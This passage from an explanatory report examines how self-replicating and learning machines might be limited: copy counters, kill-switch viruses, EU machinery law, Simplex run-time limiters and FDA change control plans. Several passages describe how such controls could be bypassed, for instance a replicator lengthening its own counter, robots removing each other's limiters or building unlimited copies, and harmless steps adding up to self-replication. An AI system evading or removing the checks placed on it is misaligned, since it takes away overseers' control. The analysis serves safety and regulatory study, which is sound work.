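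Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating space probes would wear out as a lineage "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. As in Kabamba and colleagues' simulated robot arms, small construction errors would grow from one generation to the next. In Kowald's simple model, a probe of generation n works at a level

S = qⁿ,

where S = 1 means perfect function and q is below 1. If each generation loses 5 per cent, q is 0.95. Copying becomes slower with every generation and stops when S falls below 0.1, after 45 generations.

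Living cells face the same danger, because the structures that make proteins are partly made of protein. Cells avoid it by making proteins accurately enough that errors settle at a steady level. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe this accurate but doubts that they would pay for it, since a less accurate one would be cheaper and faster to copy, and its builders would not live to see the distant generations.

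Ellery's 2025 paper on probes argues in response that precise measurement and calibration can maintain manufacturing quality. This should work if every generation can check its tools against a fixed standard, such as a wavelength of light. The problem is also smaller on the Moon. At Kowald's 5 per cent loss per generation, machines of the thirteenth generation would still work at 51 per cent, so hardware errors would not stop the population from reaching 1.6 million.

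Kowald predicts decline, which eases the concern that the machines will gain capability. But the parts that wear out could include those that enforce the limits. If a machine's copy counter failed before its printer, the machine would work less well but have fewer restrictions.

### A counter that shortens with each copy

Ellery's proposed copy counter is a row of blank memory cells attached to the building instructions, with one cell for each permitted round of copying. It imitates telomeres, which limit human cells to roughly 50 divisions. In each round, the parent goes through four steps:

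1. It physically removes one cell from its own row.
2. It starts a second counter, which allows two offspring in that round.
3. It assembles blank memory for the offspring, with a row as short as its own now is.
4. It copies the instructions across.

A machine with no cells left cannot copy itself. The parent's row of cells has to shorten along with the offspring's, or the parent could keep making copies with nearly full rows forever. Ellery prefers removing a physical cell to lowering a number in software because removing a cell is more robust.

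The second counter is the weak point. If it jams, the round never ends, the parent removes no more cells, and it can keep making offspring that each have a full allowance. Ellery compares this to cancer, because most tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, so their cells can divide without limit. A closer parallel would be a replicator that lengthened its own row, which might not be difficult for a machine that manufactures memory cells. Another warning from biology is that drugs that block telomerase don't work on the 10 to 15 per cent of cancers that maintain their telomeres without it.

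Machines limited to one offspring per round would not need a second counter. Ellery calculates that the population would then take 20 or 21 rounds to reach 1.5 million, instead of 13. The two-offspring design is faster only if a machine can build both copies at once. If it builds them one after the other, 13 rounds take as long as building 26 single copies, so the one-offspring design, with its simpler counter, is both safer and quicker.

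As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in each machine. If the machine began a third copy in one round, the virus would rewrite the stored weights so that every network only output its own weights. Setting all the weights to zero would be simpler, but thin metal whiskers can grow between components and might reconnect the circuits. The virus would need a way to detect a third copy without relying on the counter that had failed. It also could not rewrite weights woven into core rope memory, so a designer would have to choose between unchangeable instructions and a virus that can disable them.

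### Whether partial control is no control

Ellery and Eiben briefly consider letting the machines learn or evolve within limits, for example by building fixed knowledge into a network before it starts learning. They are sceptical because "partial control is no control" and may even be worse, since it creates an illusion of control.

Taken literally, this would rule out their own proposal, which combines partial controls and is modelled on the Royal Navy's air defences. Ships rely on fighter patrols, long-range missiles, short-range missiles and rapid-fire guns because none of these stops every attack, but together they can form a strong defence. If each stopped 90 per cent of incoming missiles, and their failures were unrelated, only one missile in 10,000 would get through.

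The comparison holds for copying, because a machine that made too many offspring would have to get past the counter and then find salt and metals for all of them. The comparison is much weaker for gains in capability, because most of the controls block different routes to them. Error-correcting codes don't prevent learning, and fixed weights don't prevent changes made through new instructions from Earth. If those instructions were for printing a better control circuit and came with valid check bits, none of the controls that Ellery and Eiben retain would stop the machine from printing it. The codes, the counter and the virus also depend on the same memory, so one fault there could disable all three.

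Their scepticism makes more sense if it applies only to machines that evolve. A machine that never changes doesn't develop ways around its restrictions, so an imperfect limit may hold for years, and even a limit that only delays runaway copying gives people time to respond. In an evolving population, any variant that escapes a limit leaves more offspring, so gaps in the limits matter more with each generation.

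Eiben and colleagues make a similar argument in their 2021 paper. They return to central manufacture, which Ellery and Eiben had rejected as a control, and add that people could also control the supply of a vital ingredient. Banning variation would defeat the purpose of their robots, which are supposed to evolve, so the researchers instead expect people to keep adjusting the controls, in something like an arms race.

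There is little sign of that race so far. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery doubts that a grey goo disaster is realistic, since machines can spread only as far as their resources allow. If robots do begin to evolve, Eiben and colleagues expect people to cause some of the gaps. For example, robots with big eyes or appealing movements might survive because the person in charge of the kill switch has grown fond of them.

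## European machinery law and fixed limits on learning machines

Robots that learn are already in use, and European law will soon limit what learning may change in them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that had gaps in its coverage of artificial intelligence and connected machines. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, from circular saws to industrial robots. It excludes military machines, machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories, and cars, which have their own approval and update rules.

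The regulation mainly addresses injuries to people and has no equivalent of the lower-level rule. Its environmental requirements apply only to machines that spray crops, so a robot that used up a region's metal to copy itself would not breach them. The regulation does make someone responsible for each copy. A manufacturer must be a person or an organisation, including one that makes a machine for its own use. If a warehouse robot assembled a second robot, the company running the warehouse would have to certify the new one before using it.

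### Which learning systems need an outside assessor

The makers of most machines certify their own products. For some categories, the European Union requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised. The body may examine a sample of the type, approve the maker's quality system or check each machine. One such category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. The rule also applies when the maker builds such a system into a machine, but the notified body then assesses only that system.

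A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A neural network performs a safety function if it stops a saw when a camera detects a hand, but usually not if it only controls how a robot folds laundry. A company could therefore sell a robot that learns constantly and certify it without outside help, as long as its protection came from conventional parts such as force sensors and an emergency stop.

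The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, explains why self-evolving systems are treated more strictly. They depend on data, are hard to understand from outside, act autonomously and connect to other systems, all of which can make harm more likely or more severe.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most machine-learning systems in industry are frozen, meaning engineers train them before sale and their weights never change in use. Specialists disagree about whether frozen systems need assessment by a notified body.

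On the narrow view, the term "self-evolving" covers only systems that go on learning after sale. The preamble supports this view because it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can do neither. The regulation's references to a machine's "learning phase" and to the evolution of its behaviour after sale also support it. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* points out that the regulation identifies these products by two properties, machine learning and self-evolving behaviour. If every trained network were self-evolving, the second property would add nothing to the first.

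The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the broad view, arguing that the risk comes from how a system acquired its behaviour, whether or not it is still learning. A frozen network that looks for faults in a machine will respond to patterns that nobody programmed it to recognise, so its behaviour is hard to predict on the day of sale. The preamble's reasons fit this view quite well, because a frozen network depends on data and is hard to understand. The second half of the exemption also refers to software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which is an odd description of a trained network.

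The wording seems to favour the narrow view, although the reasons behind it seem to favour the broad one. Intertek has a commercial interest in the broad view because it sells testing. The narrow view would at least single out the machines most likely to gain capability after certification, but it has a serious loophole. A company that uses fleet learning could argue that each robot stays unchanged between updates, because the training happens on a central computer.

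Official guidance might settle the matter in practice, though it would not bind the courts. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 an expert group endorsed the first four chapters of the guidance, which cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI-based safety functions.

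### Behaviour that the maker expects to change

Under the European Union's rules, the maker has to assess risks before sale, including hazards that are foreseeable at that time and could arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The preamble adds software updates that the maker already foresees. The assessment therefore covers more than an inspection of the finished product would.

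The words "foreseeable" and "intended" considerably limit what a company has to consider. A company that plans to train its robots on kitchen work must consider what might go wrong as they improve, but it may not have to consider an ability that nobody expected, such as XDOF's robots being able to unfold T-shirts after a change of language model.

The regulation also restricts what a learning machine may do in use:

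- Its control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

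The movement space is easy to check because an engineer can draw it on a factory plan, but the task is much harder to check. The preamble accepts that machines with defined tasks can learn new actions within them, so the regulation does not forbid later gains as such. The maker also defines the task. If a humanoid's task is defined as handling objects in homes and workplaces, assembling another humanoid arguably falls within it. A narrower definition, such as moving boxes between two conveyors, would restrict the robot far more but make it harder to sell.

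The law also makes a general exception when the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet a requirement fully. The maker must then come as close as possible. A company might use this exception to defend a learning robot that occasionally acted outside its task.

### How the regulation now fits with the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As adopted in 2024, it would have applied its own requirements for high-risk systems directly to machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, 2026) moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, and most of the Act no longer applies to it directly.

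According to the trade association techUK, negotiations collapsed on 28 April 2026 over which products to move. The European Parliament wanted to move every product on the original list, but the final law moved only machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German safety standards commission KAN, gives the law's publication date as 24 July. The amendments took effect three days later.

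The requirements should return through the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add equivalent ones to that regulation, and that they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring after sale is probably the most important of these for machines that gain capability after certification, because it would oblige makers to keep checking what their machines do. For about a year and a half before the deadline, machines may have to meet only the regulation's existing requirements.

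The dispute over frozen models may also determine how many machines the new requirements apply to. The AI Act, as adopted, classified an AI safety component as high-risk only if product law also required an outside assessment.

### Substantial modification

Owners often alter machines to add a function or improve performance. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) warned that a machine might no longer meet safety requirements if someone made a substantial change without the manufacturer's agreement. The regulation therefore treats some changes as the creation of a new product. Under the European Union's definition, a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

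1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine's sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It calls for a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer of the modified machine and has to certify it again. A private owner who modifies a machine for personal use is exempt. Importers and distributors face a stricter test, because they take on the manufacturer's duties if their change might affect compliance.

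No court has applied this definition yet, but its conditions suggest how it would treat some of the later gains described above:

| Change after sale | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet learning that the maker planned | No | The maker foresaw it |
| A motion from the maker's own online store | Probably not | The maker expects owners to download motions |
| A longer arm that could make the robot tip over | Probably | The robot needs extra stability |
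| A new language model that lets the robot assemble machines | Probably not | The new ability may not require a new guard |
| A higher arm speed that requires a new sensor to stop the arm | Probably | The sensor changes the safety control system |

A maker can avoid recertification by planning for change. This is reasonable if the original risk assessment covered the change, but a vague plan to "improve performance" could cover almost anything. The definition is also based on danger, and a robot can become much better at building machines without becoming more dangerous to the person beside it.

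Unplanned learning fits the definition of a modification poorly. If a robot picks up a hazardous habit through practice, nobody has modified it, so nobody becomes its new manufacturer. The original maker must still take corrective action once it has reason to believe that the robot breaches the regulation, but that depends on someone noticing the habit.

### The Simplex design

Makers also need a way to show that a machine will stay within its limits whatever it learns, but existing methods are poorly suited to this. According to another Intertek article (2025), two standards for safety-related control systems, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, call for behaviour that is defined, traceable and repeatable, and mature tools for testing evolving behaviour do not yet exist.

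One solution is to leave the learning program unverified and put a run-time limiter around it. This is a separate component, unchanged by learning, that blocks or overrides any action outside a fixed boundary. A well-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a learning controller that does the work, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

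1. The learning controller proposes a movement.
2. The monitor works out every position and speed the machine could reach before the next check if it made that movement.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine within the boundary from all of those states, the monitor allows the movement.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over, usually by braking.
5. The learning controller gets control back once the machine is comfortably inside the boundary. Without this margin, control might switch back and forth several times a second.

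A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine inside the boundary from then on. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and every movement that the monitor allows or the simple controller makes leads to another recoverable state. The machine therefore never crosses the boundary.

The argument holds even if the learning controller improves enormously or someone replaces it, because it doesn't depend on any property of the controller. It depends on the sensors being accurate, the monitor's model of the machine being correct, and nobody having tampered with the limiter.

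If the monitor and the simple controller in this design are conventional software and perform all the safety functions, the learning controller does not bring the machine into the category that always requires assessment by a notified body. The regulation therefore gives makers a commercial reason to keep learning out of their safety systems.

### A robot arm with a fixed speed and reach

In this hypothetical example, an arm must never reach more than 120 centimetres from its base or move faster than 1 metre per second. The brakes begin to work at most 0.1 seconds after a check. Until then, the motors might still accelerate the arm at up to 2 metres per second squared. The brakes then slow it at a rate of at least 5 metres per second squared.

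If the arm is moving outwards at speed v, the monitor must allow for a stopping distance of

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b,

where t is the reaction time, a the greatest acceleration and b the braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the arm covers before the brakes work, and the third is the braking distance.

The arm can gain 0.2 metres per second during the reaction time, so the monitor has to intervene at 0.8 metres per second to enforce a limit of 1. It also has to intervene before the arm gets too close to the edge:

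| Outward speed (m/s) | Before braking (cm) | Braking (cm) | Total (cm) | Monitor intervenes at (cm from base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 118.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 115.4 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 111.4 |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 101.0 |

The arm can still improve, but it cannot learn to move past 120 centimetres. It might learn to waste fewer movements, or to slow down near the edge so that it can use nearly the whole space.

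Physical changes to the arm can still make it exceed its limit. If it picks up something so heavy that its brakes work only half as well, it needs 29 centimetres to stop from 0.8 metres per second. The monitor intervenes at 101 centimetres, so the arm could reach 130. The designer has to assume the heaviest permitted load and make sure the arm cannot lift more. If the owner fits a tool that is 15 centimetres longer, its tip can go 15 centimetres too far even when the monitor works correctly.

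The monitor would also have to allow for a person walking towards the arm. At its top speed, the arm takes up to 0.3 seconds to stop, including the reaction time. Safety engineers often assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so someone approaching the arm could cover 48 centimetres before it stopped. The arm itself could travel another 19 centimetres, so the monitor would have to react when the person was still 67 centimetres away.

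The arm can also make itself safe easily, by stopping. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, and the European Union requires that neither a machine's moving parts nor anything it is holding should fall. The humanoid's simple controller would therefore have to keep it balanced, perhaps while it carried a pan of hot water. Such a controller is much harder to verify and might no longer be simple.

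### What a limiter can and cannot bound

A limiter works well for quantities that a sensor can measure and compare with a number, such as speed, force, position and energy use. Engineers could also limit which parts a robot may handle, for instance by tagging the permitted parts and requiring the gripper to read a tag before it closes.

Knowledge is harder to limit because no sensor measures it. A robot arm that has learned how to build a better arm may move exactly as it did before. Plans are also hard to limit, since a plan can consist entirely of ordinary movements. The regulation requires some learning machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions and the reasons for them to operators. This could help people notice a worrying plan, but only if the robot's account is accurate and someone is paying attention.

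A networked robot could design a machine and send the design to an outside factory without moving its arm. A limiter could prevent this by blocking the connection, but that would also cut the robot off from updates and remote language models. If the connection had to stay open, the limiter would need to distinguish dangerous designs from harmless ones. No general test can do this for every design, and a practical filter would probably rely on machine learning. If that filter performed a safety function, it might itself need assessment by a notified body.

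A limiter works well for keeping a machine within its movement space but poorly for keeping it to its task. It is therefore much more useful for preventing injuries than for enforcing a rule about what machines may build.

### Removing the limiter

The safety argument fails if someone removes or alters the limiter. The European Union requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass and that machines collect evidence of any intervention in their software. An authority could use this evidence after an accident, but the evidence would not prevent one. A company that removed a limiter might have to certify the machine again, but a private owner would not, because of the exemption for personal use.

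Engineers can make the limiter harder to remove. The motors could require a continuous signal from the limiter, as BattleBots machines do from their transmitters, so that unplugging it would stop the robot. The limiter could also have its own processor, with a program that no update can change or correct. The most secure limits are physical. A weak motor cannot exceed its maximum force whatever software the robot runs, and an owner who wanted more force would have to replace the motor.

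A robot with capable hands might be able to do that work itself. The designer could put the limiter's housing outside the robot's movement space, so that the limiter would stop the arm from touching it. But this protects the housing only from that robot, and two robots could each remove the other's limiter without leaving their own movement spaces.

A robot that obeys its own limiter could still build a second robot that has none. European law would require the second robot to be certified, but it would be assessed only if its owner presented it.

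### Permitted actions that are harmful together

A limiter that checks one movement at a time can miss harm that builds up over many. Picking up a motor, placing it in a frame and tightening a screw may each be within the limits, yet a few hundred such movements could produce another robot. A limiter with a memory could cap the number of screws a robot drives in a day, but the cap would have to allow for the robot's normal work. If a robot performs 5,000 assembly steps a day and a copy takes 100, building one copy a day would take up only 2 per cent of its steps.

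Several machines can also together cause harm that none could cause alone. If each of two arms is allowed to push with 100 newtons, they can push a person with 200 newtons from the same side. One robot might put down an open can of solvent, and another might switch on a heater beside it. A shared limiter could prevent both accidents if it received data from all the machines and had rules for such combinations.

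The regulation covers part of this problem by requiring the maker's risk assessment to include interactions between machines arranged and controlled to work as a single unit. The safety controls must also apply coherently to all of these machines. Two robots from different makers that only share a room are not such a unit. Each could have a valid certificate and a working limiter, but neither limiter would have data about the other robot.

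## American medical device law and changes approved in advance

European machinery law exempts planned changes from recertification, often without any authority reading the plan. In the United States, medical device makers can get a similar exemption, but only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews riskier devices before sale, approves their plan first. The FDA developed this system for software that learns.

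### From locked algorithms to approved plans

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) objects that requiring a new application for each update would give up a key advantage of machine learning, its ability to improve as data accumulates.

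Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019) reports that by April 2019 the FDA had authorised only locked algorithms. These stay the same until the maker releases and tests a new version. That month the FDA proposed letting makers describe future changes in advance, but acknowledged that it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal fully, according to Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019).

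In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to approve changes to medical devices in advance. Under § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, a maker may change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that FDA has approved. The law covers every type of device, so a plan could include changes to hardware. It also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the device must be good enough when first sold, unlike a newborn robot in the Triangle of Life.

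### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should then have. It also gives the expected frequency of updates.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The maker has to keep test data away from the people and programs that train the model, because a model that has already seen the test cases could score well without being any better. If a new version fails and the fault lies in the planned change, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
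3. The impact assessment compares the original device with a version that includes each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test. These plans are optional, and makers don't need one for changes too minor to require an application.

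### Which changes qualify

The 2019 proposal covered changes in performance, inputs and intended use, as a paper in the conference collection *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains. The current rules are narrower, because every planned change must keep the device within its original intended use. FDA's guidance illustrates the boundary with six imaginary devices:

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
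|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more phones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different standard |
| Ultrasound assistant | Retraining to detect abnormalities more accurately | Advertising better results for some children |
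| Feeding tube software | Retraining, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |
| Cancer imaging system | Faster detection of possible tumours | Use on new types of patient, or with a different drug dose |

In the patient monitor example, the maker retrains the model to detect emergencies better and notices that it can now also predict them, which nobody had planned. The maker has to apply again before advertising this ability, partly because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. It is unclear from the example whether the maker could release the retrained model without mentioning the new ability. The maker would also apply again only if somebody noticed the ability, and a protocol that tests only the planned changes might not reveal it.

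### Automatic and local changes

FDA will consider plans that let software update a device automatically, but it treats them as more complex and suggests that makers set clear limits on what may change. In *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a public briefing, FDA staff urge makers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. They give the same advice for devices that use generative AI.

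A plan must also specify whether each change will apply to every device or only to some. If a maker wants to adapt a device to one hospital, the plan must explain which local conditions would justify doing so. The ventilator software, for instance, may learn from the patients at a particular site.

Local changes make certification harder because two devices with the same name and the same approval can behave differently. A good result with one hospital's device is then weaker evidence that another hospital's device works well. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) notes that ethical discussion has mostly been about whether regulators should allow updates at all.

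### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorised it together with a plan, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to its diagnostic model under that plan. The new version had to meet several conditions before release:

- Its overall sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it identifies, had to meet the target set for the original device.
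- Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out, also had to meet the original target.
- No patient's data could appear in more than one of the sets used for training, tuning and testing.
- Its results for subgroups of patients had to be no worse than the previous version's, within an agreed margin.

FDA agreed to the framework, but the maker is responsible for checking each update against it. FDA staff explain in the briefing that the agency does not review a device again if the change follows the plan. The maker must keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. If the maker departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seek to have it seized or to stop its sale.

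American medical device law is stricter than the rules for software updates to cars in that the authority approves the test and the pass mark for a change beforehand. But the device maker can then make that change without going back to the authority, which is looser than the rule for carmakers, who must go back whenever an update affects an approval.

### How common plans are

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024, of which 28, or 17 per cent, had change plans approved in advance. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices in all by mid-2025, so those with plans are probably still a small minority.

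FDA's six examples give some idea of what makers want to change. Five involve retraining a model, and two let the software work with more equipment. Makers appear to have published little about how devices perform after such updates. Only 77 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported the sex or the race and ethnicity of the patients in the data. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a device was tested on the kinds of patient an update might affect.

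### Small permitted changes that add up

Updates can each pass a test and together make a device much worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* calls this bio-creep. Suppose the patient monitor originally detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and its plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points. The maker tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 emergencies. The old version detects 900 and the new one 896. Of the 40 emergencies that only one version detects, the old version detects 22 and the new one 18.

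The measured loss is 0.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of 0.8, so the update passes. If the maker had tested only 250 emergencies and found similar proportions, the interval would have been twice as wide and the update would have failed.

Suppose every update loses another 0.4 points. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, every update can pass, and after 20 updates the monitor detects 82 per cent of emergencies. If the maker compares each version with the original, the second update fails because the interval extends slightly beyond a 2-point loss.

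FDA's guidance recommends comparing an updated device with both the original device and the latest version. Fibresolve's plan keeps its overall targets fixed but compares results for subgroups with those of the previous version. If later updates use only that comparison, the software could slowly get worse for a small group of patients while its overall results remain acceptable.

An unacceptable update can still pass a fixed comparison by luck. If a maker tests 20 unacceptable updates, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* therefore distinguishes simple approval policies from those that control the error rate over a whole series. Even a guarantee for the series can be weak. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning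 algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that some methods limit errors only relative to the best available sequence of updates, which could be very poor.

Improvements can add up too, and none of FDA's examples sets an upper limit on performance. The cancer imaging system, for instance, may become faster as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. That makes sense in medicine, but in a factory, a plan with only minimum standards would let a robot become reliable enough to assemble other robots, as in the earlier 100-step example.

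A regulator could use the same kind of plan to limit a machine's capability. The protocol might require the maker to test whether each new version can assemble a robot, and to reject any version that succeeds. But a failed attempt would be convincing evidence that the machine lacks this ability only if the testers had tried hard to make it succeed, and the maker would have little incentive to do that.

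### Vague plans and weak monitoring

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* also criticized FDA's 2019 paper for containing no specific requirements for the protocol. The later guidance is far more detailed, with an appendix of 83 numbered entries on matters such as missing data, the choice of test cases and whether a maker can return devices to an earlier version. These are recommendations, though, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The public may see only a summary of the plan, because makers can withhold trade secrets.

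Some surgeons are more worried about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay useful improvements for patients. The FDA has to approve plans broad enough to be useful, but each additional change a plan allows makes it harder to predict how the device will turn out.

Monitoring after sale is a weaker part of the scheme. FDA expects makers to track how their devices perform, but its guidance allows them to explain why they do not need a plan for monitoring real-world performance. By law, FDA "may require" a maker to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan, so this duty is not automatic. Monitoring matters because a model can become less accurate even when nobody updates it, for instance if a hospital buys a new scanner.

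FDA has since given this more attention. *From Bench to Bedside* describes 2025 draft guidance on detecting such changes in data and responding to safety problems. In August 2026, FDA asked for advice on regulating generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### When no maker controls the updates

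The scheme assumes that an identifiable maker decides when to update a device, tests each version and keeps the records. Even some medical software doesn't fit that assumption well. Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA when it published the 2019 proposal, now wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb opposes both treating these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

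A device that changed itself would also have to carry out the protocol by collecting new cases, keeping some of them for testing, obtaining the right answers, and rejecting any version that failed. The maker could put the tests and pass marks in a separate program that learning cannot alter, much like a run-time limiter. But clinicians often supply the right answers, so the device could not carry out the whole protocol alone. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes change control plans as central to regulating medical AI that keeps evolving, but says it is still unclear who is accountable when such a system acts without human involvement.

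Testing would also slow down a fleet of robots that learn together. Suppose a plan for AGIBOT's robots required 100 attempts at brewing tea, each lasting four minutes, before every update. All 16 robots working at once would need about half an hour, whereas the company's system can send out new programs within minutes. To follow such a plan, a company would have to release far fewer versions and take its robots off their work for each test.

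A machine's plan does not automatically cover whatever the machine builds. FDA authorises each plan for one version of one device, so a product with a different design would generally need its own application. Even an exact copy may not be covered, because FDA also regulates how makers produce their devices, and for the riskiest ones it must refuse approval if the production methods or facilities do not meet its standards. If a hospital robot assembled a copy of itself in a storeroom, FDA would first have to work out who the manufacturer was. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes international principles that regulators finalised in August 2026. These would be little help with the robot's body, because they address only software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

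The American rule for comparing a new medical device with an older one would suit machines that build machines. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, known as the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the law requires makers to compare the new device with the version of the predicate that FDA originally authorised. The revised lower-level rule in the worked example similarly excludes anything a builder has gained since its own certification.

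The baseline can still move if the maker submits the changed version in a new application and FDA clears it, because that version can then become a predicate for later devices. A line of devices could therefore become steadily more capable, although FDA would have reviewed each new baseline.
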